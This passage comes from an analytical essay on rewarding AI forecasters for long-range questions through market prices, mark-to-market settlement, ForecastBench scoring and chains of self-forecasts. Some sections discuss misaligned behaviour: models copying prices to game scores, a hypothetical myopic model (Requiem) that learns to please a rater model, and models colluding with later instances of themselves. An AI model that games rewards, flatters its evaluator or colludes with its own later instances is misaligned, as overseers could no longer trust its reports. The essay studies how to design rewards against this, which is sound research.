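Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied, also in 2006, that prices are more informative if traders are cautious. If an extra dollar matters less to traders the richer they are, they bet in proportion to how far they disagree with the price. The price then equals the average belief, weighted by each trader's wealth. This holds exactly when utility is the logarithm of wealth. In the two examples, the price would be 0.39 and 0.79.

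Real traders probably fall somewhere between these models, and short-term markets have a good record. Maresca cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five US presidential elections, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. On the eve of an election, the market's average error was 1.33 percentage points. But neither model accounts for how long a trader has to wait to be paid.

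### Why long-dated prices drift towards 50%

Someone who buys a contract on an event in 2056 ties up money for 30 years. At 4% interest, $1 in the bank would grow to 1.04³⁰ = $3.24. Suppose every trader believes the event has a 60% chance, cares only about expected winnings and holds the contract to the end. Buying "yes" at price π makes sense only if 0.60 is more than 3.24π, so π must be below 0.185. Buying "no" costs 1 − π and pays an expected 0.40, so it makes sense only if π is above 0.877. Nobody trades at prices between 0.185 and 0.877, even though everybody agrees that the right price is 0.60.

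More generally, if money grows by a factor of G before the market resolves, a trader who thinks the probability is q won't trade at any price between q/G and 1 − (1 − q)/G. The table shows this no-trade range for two beliefs at 4% interest.

| Years to resolution | Traders believe 60% | Traders believe 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.555 to 0.630 | 0.046 to 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.405 to 0.730 | 0.034 to 0.358 |
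| 30 | 0.185 to 0.877 | 0.015 to 0.707 |

The range in the last column is very lopsided. If the price of an unlikely event is too low, traders can buy "yes" cheaply and soon correct it. If the price is too high, they have to buy "no" for nearly a dollar and wait. Over 30 years, the price of an event that everyone considers 5% likely could stay at 0.70 without anyone having a reason to bet against it. A trader who expects to sell sooner might still bet against it, and mark-to-market schemes rely on that possibility.

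Antweiler formalised this asymmetry in a 2012 model, which Maresca describes. Prices below 50% tend to be too high and prices above 50% too low, and the error grows with the time left until the outcome is known. If a contract worth 0.20 sells for 0.18, the buyer of "yes" can expect a return of 11.1%. If it sells for 0.22, the buyer of "no" pays 0.78 for something worth 0.80 and can expect a return of 2.6%.

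Page and Clemen found the same pattern in 2013, in more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets on the prediction market Intrade. According to Maresca, prices were fairly well calibrated close to resolution. With more than 100 days to go, prices of 0.20 and 0.80 were 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points too close to 50%. By the formula given earlier, such a price is as good a label as about 59 comparable outcomes if its bias is 4.7 points, but only about 7 if its bias is 10.9 points.

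These markets don't show what would happen over decades. Maresca extended Page and Clemen's fitted model to a two-year horizon, where the model gave biases of more than 30 percentage points for events with probabilities of 5% and 95%. Maresca considers biases that large implausible. Traders also usually have less information about distant events, so the cost of waiting may not explain all of the measured bias.

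### Paying interest on positions

The obvious remedy is for the market to pay interest on the money traders have tied up. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. At the start of 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket paid 4%. If the rate equals what traders could earn elsewhere and the price stays steady, the no-trade range disappears.

Few long-dated contracts have had time to open and resolve since then, so Maresca tested the idea in simulated markets whose traders were copies of the language model GPT-5.2. Each market had ten traders with $10,000 each. Five were told to have a high tolerance for risk and five a medium one. The event they traded on had a true probability of either 5% or 95%. Each trader privately saw 200 random draws with that probability, then traded for ten rounds. Traders could put leftover money into a safe investment or a riskier one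 modelled on the stock market. Maresca ran 100 markets in each of four setups, which paired a horizon of four days or two years with either interest or no interest.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of final price (points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between bid and offer (points) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

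Without interest, the longer horizon added 0.72 percentage points to the average error, whereas Antweiler's model, adapted to the experiment, had predicted about 6 points. Interest reduced the error by an estimated 0.60 points, or 83% of the added error, but this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.3. The effect of interest on participation is much clearer. Maresca suggests that the extra participation may be worth more than the improvement in accuracy, because thin markets are easier to manipulate.

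The small error is weak evidence about markets that run for decades. Maresca left out traders with a low tolerance for risk because they rarely entered the market in trial runs, but a long wait deters those traders most. The simulation also gave traders equally good evidence at both horizons. This isolates the effect of waiting, but good evidence about 2060 is much harder to get than good evidence about next week.

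The traders' good evidence may also explain why the bias was so small. A no-trade range lets a wrong price go uncorrected, but it doesn't push the price in any direction. Traders who start with good estimates will place their first orders near the right price, and little will move it away over ten rounds. In a contract that stays open for decades, an error that arose along the way could last for years. The simulation results hint at this, since errors grew from round to round and were largest in the two-year markets without interest.

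Interest at the bank rate also helps traders less if they would otherwise buy shares. Suppose shares return 10% a year, the market pays 4% a year on the value of a position, and the price stays constant. A trader who thinks an event is 60% likely, ignores risk and puts the interest into shares would not trade at prices between 0.533 and 0.645 if the market resolves in two years. If it resolves in 30 years, the range would be 0.055 to 0.963. Risk makes shares less attractive than this calculation assumes, but Maresca too notes that two years is short compared with questions about the climate. A market on fusion in 2060 would probably need to pay close to the return on shares, and traders would have to trust it to survive until then.

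### How ForecastBench treats unresolved questions

The benchmark ForecastBench originally used interim prices for evaluation as well. Half of its score came from questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Every night, the system scored each unresolved market question by the squared difference between the forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast, which was the market price or, on platforms without trading, the users' combined forecast (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Once the question resolved, a score against the outcome replaced the interim one. The other half came from questions about published data, with horizons of 7 days to 10 years, which the system scored only once the data was available.

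Karger and colleagues justified the interim scores by arguing that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as resolution approaches. This is a good argument when a question closes next week, but not when it closes in ten years.

Interim scoring also made copying very effective for models that saw a recent crowd forecast in their prompts. If that forecast was 0.10 and the crowd later moved to 0.13, a model that copied it would get a penalty of only 0.0009, while a model that worked out its own answer of 0.30 would get 0.029, even if 0.30 was the better estimate. With otherwise identical instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score on market questions improved from 0.133 to 0.107 when it saw the crowd forecast. Some of that gain probably came from better forecasting, since crowd forecasts are useful evidence, but we can't tell how much from a score that mixes outcomes with crowd forecasts.

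In October 2025, the benchmark's developers changed how it ranks forecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it now adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question, and that the market's Brier score determines the difficulty of a market question. They don't say how it treats questions that are still open, but Dominus, working from the scoring code and published data, describes market scores as based only on resolved questions. On the main leaderboard, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due.

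This suggests that ForecastBench no longer scores open questions against the crowd. The superforecasters' market score is consistent with this, because by August 2026 it was based on only 57 resolved questions from a July 2024 round. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

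The price therefore now serves as a baseline for forecasts instead of a substitute for the outcome. A forecaster who submits the due-date price gets an adjusted score of zero, and one who is closer to the outcome than the price was does better than zero. The drawback is that long-range forecasts don't count until their questions resolve. For example, one benchmark question from September 2025 was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The old rule would have scored every forecaster on it the next day, but under the new rule they may have to wait until the end of the decade.

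A model can still score well by copying market prices when its forecasts are scored against outcomes. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying worked because the prices were accurate, so GPT-4.5's score is weak evidence of how well it could forecast without them.

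### Knowing better than the market

A model scored against the current price gets its best score by matching it, even when it has good evidence that the price is wrong, so this rule could discourage forecasts that are more accurate than the price. Dominus reports that the superforecasters on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, compared with 0.100 for the market price. Their departures from the price made their forecasts more accurate on balance, but scoring against the price would have counted every departure as an error. With so few questions, the difference in Brier scores could still be luck.

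This limit has mattered little so far for many language models, because their forecasts added no useful information to the price. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measured how much better the price combined with a model's forecast predicts outcomes than the price alone. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, up to May 2026, the average gain in log score was about 0.001. For superforecasters it was about 0.09, though in only one round.

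Weaker models also have a lot to learn from prices. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 when they saw it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. A model would improve a lot if training on prices could teach it to reach the same answers from the news alone.

The best systems have less to gain from being scored against market prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a system from the company Cassi AI was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus puts the system's Brier score 0.022 better than the market price's, though this lead could also be luck. If the advantage is real, training the system to match prices would tend to remove it.

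The limit applies to the reward, but the model can sometimes become more accurate than the prices it learned from. Because it doesn't see the price, it learns the average price for a given kind of evidence, which averages out random errors in individual prices. It would still learn any error that recurs across contracts, such as the drift towards 50% in long-dated ones. And if a careful reading of the engineering literature justified 0.05 for fusion in 2060 while the market price was 0.30, the model would lose 0.0625 for each honest answer, and training would push its forecast back towards 0.30.

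## Mark-to-market rewards: paying for later changes in price

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Every day until then, the futures exchange revalues each open position at the current price and moves money from the losers to the winners, a procedure called marking to market. A developer could reward a forecasting model in the same way. The model would bet for or against fusion supplying 1% of the world's electricity in 2060, and would gain or lose reward each time the market price changed.

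### Daily settlement

CME Group's *Mark-to-Market* explains the procedure on its American futures exchanges. For corn, staff set the day's settlement price from the trades made between 13:14 and 13:15 Central Time. A trader's profit or loss for the day is the change in settlement price since the previous day. A trader whose account falls below the required minimum has to add money or risk losing the position.

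Suppose a model pays 0.40 for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. The price then moves to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.70, and then the event happens. The payments are +0.15, −0.20, +0.35 and +0.30, which add up to 0.60. A single payment at the end would also have been 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

This holds for any sequence of prices. Let x be the number of contracts (negative for a bet against the event), P₀ the first price, P₁, P₂ and so on the later prices, and Y the outcome, 1 or 0. If the model holds the position through all T periods until resolution, it receives

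x(P₁ − P₀) + x(P₂ − P₁) + … + x(Y − P₍T−1₎) = x(Y − P₀).

When the rewards are added together, each interim price appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total therefore depends only on the first price and the actual outcome, even if the market was badly wrong for decades in between.

### Turning a bet into a forecast

Rewarding a model only for trading profit does not reveal the probability it assigns to an outcome. If the price is 0.40, a model that puts the probability at 0.45 and a model that puts it at 0.90 both maximise expected profit by buying as many contracts as they can. The developer has to tie the size of the bet to the reported probability.

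Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, work out which bet corresponds to each proper scoring rule. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who reports r when the price is P buys 2(r − P) contracts. The profit is

2(r − P)(Y − P) = [(P − Y)² − (r − Y)²] + (r − P)².

The part in square brackets is the amount by which the forecast beats the price on the Brier score. The last term is a bonus for being far from the price, regardless of who turns out to be right. In one of their examples, the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.60 and the forecaster says 0.90. The forecaster is further from the truth than the market, but their expected profit is still 0.08: −0.08 for accuracy plus 0.16 for distance. Conversely, Gu and colleagues mention a leaderboard on which every AI trader lost money, although several had better scores than the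 market.

A developer who wants honest probabilities should therefore subtract (r − P)² from the profit and reward only the improvement over the price. If the developer gives the reward before the question resolves, a later price C replaces Y, and the model's best report is its expectation of C.

Unlike a reward for matching today's price, a mark-to-market reward can favour a forecast that differs from it. Suppose the price is 0.40 and the model expects it to reach 0.52 on average. A reward for matching today's price would penalise a report of 0.52 by 0.0144. The mark-to-market reward gives the same report 0.0144 on average, and gives nothing for repeating 0.40. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on market forecasts will have difficulty surpassing the market, and recommends using them alongside outcomes. Basing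 the reward on later price changes removes this particular limit, since a model can earn a reward by predicting where the price will move.

### What early stopping and discounting remove

If the developer stops after k periods, the interim prices cancel as before and the total reward is x(Pₖ − P₀). For a fixed position, twelve monthly rewards therefore add up to the same total as one reward at the end of the year, but they provide feedback sooner.

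Mark-to-market rewards can help a model that revises its forecast as news arrives, because each revision is rewarded separately. Xu and colleagues point out that a final outcome gives little information about which search or reasoning step was useful, while a price history provides many intermediate targets. They add that these prices may reflect thin trading or herding.

The payment lost by stopping early is x(Y − Pₖ). This loss is zero on average if the model expects the price at that date to equal its own probability for the event. Otherwise the model has a reason to report a different probability, as it would with any biased stand-in for the outcome.

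Discounting has a similar effect, even if the payments continue to the end. Reinforcement learning algorithms often give less weight to later rewards, for example by multiplying the payment in period t by γ^(t−1), where γ is slightly below 1. The total then becomes x(A − P₀), where A is a weighted average of the later prices and the outcome. The weight on the outcome is γ^(T−1). With 35 yearly payments, from 2027 to 2061, the outcome has these weights:

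| Discount factor γ | Weight on the outcome | Weight on interim prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 97% |

With a yearly discount factor γ of 0.95, about half the weight is on prices from the first 14 years. Human traders discount future payments too, so Maresca tested paying them interest to compensate for waiting. A developer can set γ to 1, but the rewards due in the 2050s still won't be available until then.

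### Buying a contract that looks overpriced

Suppose the model gives fusion in 2060 a probability of 0.30 and the market price is 0.40. The model also predicts that the price will reach 0.55 next year, because several companies are about to demonstrate new reactors. It considers the demonstrations impressive but almost irrelevant to the cost of electricity. The table shows the model's expected payments on one contract.

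| | Buy | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| First year (0.40 to 0.55) | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| From then until resolution (0.55 to 0.30) | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | −0.10 | +0.10 |

A reward paid after one year favours buying, and a reward paid at resolution favours selling. If the developer asks for a probability and uses the Brier version, the best report is 0.55 under the one-year reward and 0.30 under the reward at resolution. Training on the one-year reward would move the model's forecast further from its own estimate than training on today's price would.

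If most traders foresaw the rise, they would buy now and the price would already be close to 0.55. The example therefore works only if the model predicts a change in opinion that most traders have missed. A system trained on thousands of price histories could plausibly do this, because it could learn how publicity moves prices without learning anything about fusion.

The summing identity also depends on the model keeping its position. A model that can change its position would buy now, sell after a year and then bet against the event, for an expected total of 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. Its first bet would then be a poor guide to its belief, even if the payments continued until 2061. Gu and colleagues compare holding a position with adjusting it. A trader who holds every bet to resolution needs forecasts closer to the truth than the price is, while one who keeps adjusting needs forecasts that predict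 the next price better than today's price does. Only the second advantage can be measured while a question is still open, which makes it tempting as a training signal. To keep the reward tied to the truth, the developer has to fix the position when the model makes the forecast.

The same reversal can occur outside markets. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) tested hand-picked economic policies in a simulator and describes a "reward-horizon inversion", in which a policy that could plausibly stabilise the economy in the long run may score worse over a short horizon. The test does not establish that the policies were right in the long run. In one scenario, with high inflation and weak output, whether the policy raised or lowered the short-run score depended on how much weight the score gave to inflation and to output.

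### Beauty contests and resale

Economists have studied traders with short horizons since at least 1936, when John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers chose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average choice. A sensible reader would ignore personal taste and pick the faces that other readers were likely to pick, knowing that those readers were reasoning the same way.

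Harrison and Kreps (1978) show in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* how the right to resell a stock can change its price. They call investors speculative if this right makes them willing to pay more than they would if they had to keep the stock forever. In their example, a stock pays a dividend of 0 or 1 each period, and two groups of investors disagree about how one period's dividend affects the next. The table shows what each group would pay to keep the stock forever, and the market price when resale is possible.

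| Latest dividend | Group 1 would pay | Group 2 would pay | Price with resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 24/13 = 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.91 | 27/13 = 2.08 |

After a period without a dividend, group 1 thinks a dividend in the next period is more likely than group 2 does. If the price were 1.45, members of group 1 would buy the stock, wait for a dividend and sell to group 2 at 1.91. They value this plan at 1.75, although they would pay only 1.33 for the stock if they had to keep it. Group 2 can likewise plan to sell back to group 1 later, and the price rises above what anyone would pay for the dividends alone.

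The example forbids short selling, so pessimists can't push the price down. On a prediction market they can buy "no" contracts, so there is no similar reason for prices to be too high. Harrison and Kreps believed speculation would persist without the ban but would be harder to see.

### Guessing the next average opinion

This problem can arise even when traders agree on how to interpret evidence. In *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, Allen, Morris and Shin (2006) study rational traders who start from the same assumptions but have different private evidence. Each buys in one period and sells in the next, so cares only about the next price.

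Their argument starts with a simple case in which nobody learns anything over time. Imagine a contract that will pay an amount equal to θ, the cost of fusion electricity in 2060. Public evidence suggests a cost of y, with precision α (precision is 1 divided by the variance). Each trader i also has a private estimate xᵢ, equal to θ plus an independent error, with precision β. The trader's best estimate weights the two by their precision:

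Eᵢ[θ] = (1 − w)y + wxᵢ, where w = β/(α + β).

Across a large number of traders, the private errors average out. The average opinion is therefore (1 − w)y + wθ. A trader who wants to guess that average knows y and w but not θ, and has to substitute a personal estimate of θ:

(1 − w)y + w[(1 − w)y + wxᵢ] = (1 − w²)y + w²xᵢ.

The weight on the private estimate has fallen from w to w². Guessing the average of these guesses reduces it to w³, and so on. After k rounds, the average guess is

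(1 − wᵏ)y + wᵏθ,

so the weight on private evidence is (β/(α + β))ᵏ. Suppose the public estimate is $100 per megawatt-hour, the true cost will be $60, and private and public evidence are equally precise, so w = 0.5.

| Rounds k | Weight on private evidence | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | $80.00 |
| 2 | 0.250 | $90.00 |
| 5 | 0.031 | $98.75 |
| 10 | 0.001 | $99.96 |

If each year's price is the traders' average guess of next year's price, a contract with ten years left trades at almost exactly the public estimate, even though pooling the traders' private estimates would reveal the true cost.

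Real traders can learn from prices, which weakens the result considerably. In the full model of Allen and colleagues, traders see past and current prices, which reflect some of the other traders' private evidence but also random changes in the amount for sale. Averaged over those random changes, the price lies between the simple formula's value and the traders' average estimate. It is still further from the truth than the average estimate at every date before the last, and it approaches the truth slowly.

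The size of the effect depends on how willing traders are to take risks. The simple formula is nearly right if they are so cautious that prices carry almost no information, but the effect almost disappears if they mind risk so little that prices reveal nearly everything. Traders who hold to the end also reduce the effect. In a two-period version with very noisy prices, they raise the first-period weight on the truth from w² to w. Allen and colleagues cite simulations in which short-lived and long-lived traders produced fairly similar prices, so the effect may be modest in practice. Nobody seems to have measured it in a prediction market that runs for decades.

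This is consistent with the martingale property, which applies to one forecaster's own beliefs, not to an average over people with different evidence. A trader with a private estimate of $60 has an overall estimate of $80 and expects to have the same estimate next year. But the trader expects the average opinion to be $90, because other people don't have that private estimate.

A model rewarded after one year, like a short-lived trader, does best by underweighting its own analysis and overweighting public information. If the people in the market also plan to sell within a year, the price the model is trying to predict also reflects too little private analysis and too much public information.

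### Being right too early

Mark-to-market payments can also force out a trader who is certain to be right in the end. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two identical contracts on German government bonds. A trader buys one in London for 240,000 marks, sells the other in Frankfurt for 245,000, and puts down deposits totalling 6,500. The prices must eventually meet, which guarantees a profit of 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader must pay 5,000 at once, and anyone without the money has to close the position at a loss.

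Professional traders mostly use other people's money, which makes this worse. Their investors can't judge the strategy, so they judge the trader by recent results. In a numerical example, an asset is certain to be worth 1.00 in the last of three periods. Pessimistic traders have pushed its price down to 0.90, and well-informed traders invest all their funds, 0.20, in it. If the pessimism deepens, the price falls to 0.764. Losses and investors' withdrawals cut the informed traders' funds to 0.164, so they have to sell some of their holdings. Buying the asset and holding it to the last period would now return 31%, up from 11%, but the informed traders own less of it.

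Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that investors may be slow to withdraw, and that traders with independent money could step in. They answer that after a very large shock, most traders who understand the market have already invested all they can. They also describe a boss who is unsure of a subordinate's ability and closes the subordinate's losing position before anyone knows whether the trade was right.

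A training algorithm can have the same effect on forecasts. Suppose a model answers the fusion question 16 times. In 12 answers it bets on fusion, and in 4 it argues that the demonstrations are irrelevant and bets against. The price rises from 0.40 to 0.55, so each bet on fusion earns 0.15 and each bet against loses 0.15. The average reward is +0.075, so the algorithm makes the reasoning behind the 12 answers more likely and the reasoning behind the 4 less likely. If the price falls to 0.05 ten years later, the model may no longer produce the sceptical argument, which would leave the algorithm with no sceptical answers to reinforce.

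As with any proxy for the final outcome, unpredictable errors in these rewards will tend to cancel across thousands of questions. The rewards do harm when they repeatedly penalise the same kind of sound argument at first, as they might penalise scepticism about a fashionable technology during a long boom. A developer could store the old answers and train on them again after the boom, but this brings back the long wait that early rewards were meant to avoid.

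### Training on stock returns

For a question about a future stock price, the later price is the outcome, so there is no gap between consensus and truth. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, trained two models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, on such questions. The models looked up prices and news available on a given date, then forecast a stock's return over 1 to 126 trading days. The training data covered 2011 to 2023, and the tests began in May 2025.

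After training on worked examples, the models received a reward of zero for predicting the wrong direction and up to 1 for the right direction, depending on how close the predicted size of the move was to the actual size. Together, the two stages raised the larger model's score from 27.4 to 54.7 out of 100. The best other model, GLM-5.3, scored 52.4, and a simple rule based on recent price trends scored 42.0.

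However, Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which the evidence pointed towards what later happened, and they had to know the outcomes to choose those tasks. On all 412 candidate tasks from the last test period, the larger model scored 35.2, the simple rule 28.3 and the smaller model 25.9.

The reward also doesn't encourage models to forecast the expected return. Suppose a stock is equally likely to rise 5% or fall 4%, so its expected return is +0.5%. A forecast of +0.5% would score 0.09 on average, and a forecast of +5% would score 0.50. The reward therefore favours large forecasts, and the median size of the smaller model's forecasts grew from 14% to 79% of the actual move. An honest forecast of the expected return is usually smaller than the move that follows, because possible gains and losses partly cancel, although Guo and colleagues treat small forecasts as a weakness.

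Some of the improvement was real skill. The smaller model predicted the right direction 72.1% of the time after training, up from 65.1%. Scaling up the untrained model's forecasts by the best factor for each horizon raised its score only to 34.2, while training raised it to 47.0. These results show that models can learn from later price changes over periods of up to about six months, but they provide little evidence about whether such changes are a good stand-in for an event in 2060.

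### The Save 2050 proposal

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes futures-style settlement for predictions about the middle of the century. The planned platform would collect forecasts from people and AI systems. Language models would first turn vague claims into precise ones with dates and sources. The platform would then score long-range forecasts periodically, using early indicators and the consensus of later forecasters, and let forecasters sell their positions before resolution. The paper reports no trial of this design.

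Zhang and colleagues recognise the main weakness, which is that interim scores have no anchor, meaning a point at which a real outcome enters the score. A futures price meets the commodity's actual price when the contract expires, but a prediction about 2050 has no equivalent in the meantime. They would therefore label interim scores as provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts. They would also score forecasters against one another, which they call an "artificial anchor", though this still compares opinions with other opinions.

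Letting forecasters sell their positions lets them get paid sooner, but it creates the resale incentive that Harrison and Kreps described. A forecaster who plans to sell in 2030 earns whatever a buyer will pay then, and only someone who still holds the position in 2050 is paid according to what happened.

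## Scoring forecasts against the model's own later forecasts

A developer with no market or panel to consult can ask the model the same question again later and score the first forecast against the new answer. In *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research in April 2026, Arun proposes replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. At each date the model predicts what it will forecast at the next date, and only the last forecast is scored against the real outcome.

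### A model that works only for quick rewards

Arun had in mind a "myopic fitness-seeker", a model that seeks only rewards that arrive soon after it answers. In the post's hypothetical example, set in 2032, a model of this kind called Requiem makes excellent forecasts for the next week or two, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters. But when asked in August about a November election, it gives a polished argument that soon turns out to be wrong, even about intermediate events it should have been able to predict.

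Requiem's training is the cause. Its developer could check forecasts against reality only if they resolved within about a month, and scored longer ones by another model's immediate rating of the answer. Requiem therefore learned to make accurate short-term forecasts, but for longer ones it learned to give answers that the other model would rate highly. It may well be able to forecast the election, but its training never rewarded accuracy on questions that far ahead.

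### From August to November

Arun splits the election forecast into three monthly links. The table adds invented forecasts for a candidate who goes on to win.

| Date | What the model predicts | Forecast | Compared with | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September answer | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.004 |
| 7 September | Its October answer | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.008 |
| 7 October | The election result | 0.61 | 1 | 0.152 |

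The argument for honesty works backwards from the November outcome. The October forecast is scored against that outcome with a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by reporting its real estimate. The September forecast is scored against the October one, so the model does best by reporting what it expects its October estimate to be on average. By the martingale property, that average equals its September estimate. The same reasoning applies to August. Every reward arrives within a month, soon enough to influence a myopic model, yet the best policy at each step is to estimate who will win.

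A market price can contain a bias that traders foresee but have no reason to correct before they sell. Arun argues that a chain of forecasts is different, because if the model could predict a mistake in its October forecast, it would have a reason to avoid that mistake in October. This assumes that the October model is at least as good at detecting the mistake as the earlier model.

The October model also needs all the information the September model had. Otherwise private evidence loses weight at each step in the chain, as it does among the short-term traders studied by Allen and colleagues. Software can easily fail to carry this information forward. *AlphaBet* (2026) covers forecasting agents that answer the same question at successive dates. One of its comparison systems keeps a running record of its evidence and unresolved questions but erases it before each new date. The same system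 keeps its yes-or-no forecasts between 0.05 and 0.95. If the later forecasts in a chain were limited to that range, an earlier forecast for a 1% event would score best at 0.05 or above.

The developer must also reward each answer separately. The October forecast affects two penalties, one for its distance from September's answer and one for its distance from the outcome. A model minimizing the sum of these penalties would report the midpoint between its September answer and its real October estimate, which is 0.565 in the example. Myopia helps because a model that optimizes only its next reward would not adjust its October forecast to improve its September score. Arun also raises a related concern, that a model might learn to collude with its later instances, but is unsure how serious it is.

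### Learning a guess from a guess

Arun compares the scheme to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. It updates an estimate V by the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

| Symbol | General meaning | In the election example |
|---|---|---|
| s, s′ | Current and next state | The situation on 7 August and on 7 September |
| V(s), V(s′) | Estimates made in those states | The forecasts 0.58 and 0.52 |
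| r | Reward received in between | 0, because no outcome has arrived |
| γ | Discount factor | 1, meaning no discount |
| α | Learning rate | The share of the gap that one update closes, such as 0.1 |

The August estimate becomes 0.58 + 0.1 × (0.52 − 0.58) = 0.574. At the last link, the outcome gives a reward of 1 and no later estimate follows, so the October estimate becomes 0.61 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.61) = 0.649. A language model doesn't store an estimate for each situation, so the developer would adjust its weights instead. Arun hopes that a capable model would make good forecasts before any such training, once it understands how the developer will score it.

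Sutton developed the theory behind the method in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), though Samuel's checkers program had used the method in 1959. In Sutton's example, a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday when asked on Monday, and 75% when asked on Tuesday. The method immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday, while a conventional method waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers that forecast depending on whether it rains.

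A later forecast can be a better label than the outcome because, like a market price, it is usually less noisy. Sutton imagines a player who reaches an unfamiliar position in a board game, moves from there into a position that usually loses, and wins anyway. The win was luck, so the player should rate the unfamiliar position as bad, which it would learn from the next position but not from the outcome.

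In *Temporal-Difference Networks*, Sutton and Tanner (2015) tested a 25-link chain much like Arun's. A program watched a marker move at random among seven positions and predicted whether it would be at either end a given number of steps later. The program adjusted each prediction using the one for the next shorter interval. After 50 steps of data, its typical error 25 steps ahead was 0.129, compared with 0.297 for a program that learned from outcomes. After 200 steps, the errors were 0.049 and 0.118.

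That chain had an advantage that a forecast about 2060 lacks. Its shortest prediction was checked against a real observation at every step, and the marker kept returning to the same seven positions. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) shows that the method helps exactly when different starting points tend to lead to the same intermediate states, and that its benefit can otherwise vanish. Monthly inflation forecasts involve many similar situations. The year 2045 will happen only once, though a language model may still learn something from situations that partly resemble it.

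### Why the chain needs a real outcome

Without a final outcome to score against, a model that always answers 50% matches its own later forecasts perfectly and is never penalised. An honest model that moves from 0.50 to 0.60 and then to 0.45 as evidence arrives receives penalties of 0.010 and 0.023. The reward therefore favours the model that ignores evidence. Any other constant answer would score equally well, including 0% for an event that is almost certain.

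An anchor at the end of the chain changes this, starting with the last link and working backwards. If the October evidence supports 0.61, the expected penalty is 0.238 for an honest answer and 0.250 for an answer of 0.50. The scoring therefore rewards the October model for moving away from 0.50. Once it does, a September model that still answers 0.50 no longer predicts the October answer correctly.

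In training, the correction can take a long time to reach the earliest predictions. Sutton notes that the basic method changes only the last prediction on the first pass through a sequence, and that each earlier one needs a further pass. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to remove the bias can grow exponentially with the length of the delay. For stored data, Sutton suggests correcting the last prediction first and then working backwards, but this isn't yet possible for a question about 2060 because the last prediction hasn't been made.

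### How a small bias accumulates

Suppose the model has a slight preference for optimistic answers and expects its later versions to share it. Arun represents this as a bonus of b × p for reporting p, added to the expected reward. Let m be the next forecast that the model expects on average. Under the Brier score the model maximises −(p − m)² + bp, apart from a term it can't affect, and the best report is

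p = m + b/2.

With b = 0.02, each link adds one percentage point to the forecast. Over a chain of 30 links, an event with a real probability of 0.30 gets a first forecast of 0.60.

Under the log score, the best report satisfies p = m + b × p(1 − p). Each link then multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by about 1.02. The table compares the two after 30 links.

| Real probability | First forecast, Brier score | First forecast, log score |
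|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Arun describes the growth as linear under the Brier score and exponential under the log score. The exponential growth does less damage here, because the log score's shift is tiny when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Both shifts depend on the size of the bonus relative to the reward, so doubling the Brier reward would halve the Brier shift.

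Some errors count only once because the links don't add to them. For example, if the model has too little knowledge of elections, every link carries the same poor estimate. Arun also expects training to quickly remove the errors that do accumulate, since a biased forecast visibly differs from the next one.

Detecting bias seems to take much less data when a forecast is scored against the model's next forecast than when it is scored against the outcome. If monthly revisions are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 100 revisions has a standard error of 0.005, which is small enough to reveal a bias of 0.01. The last forecast is scored against the outcome, and measuring its bias with the same precision takes about 8,400 questions if their probabilities are near 0.30. Training can therefore make the model's forecasts consistent with one another long before it can make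 them accurate.

### A chain that ends in 2061

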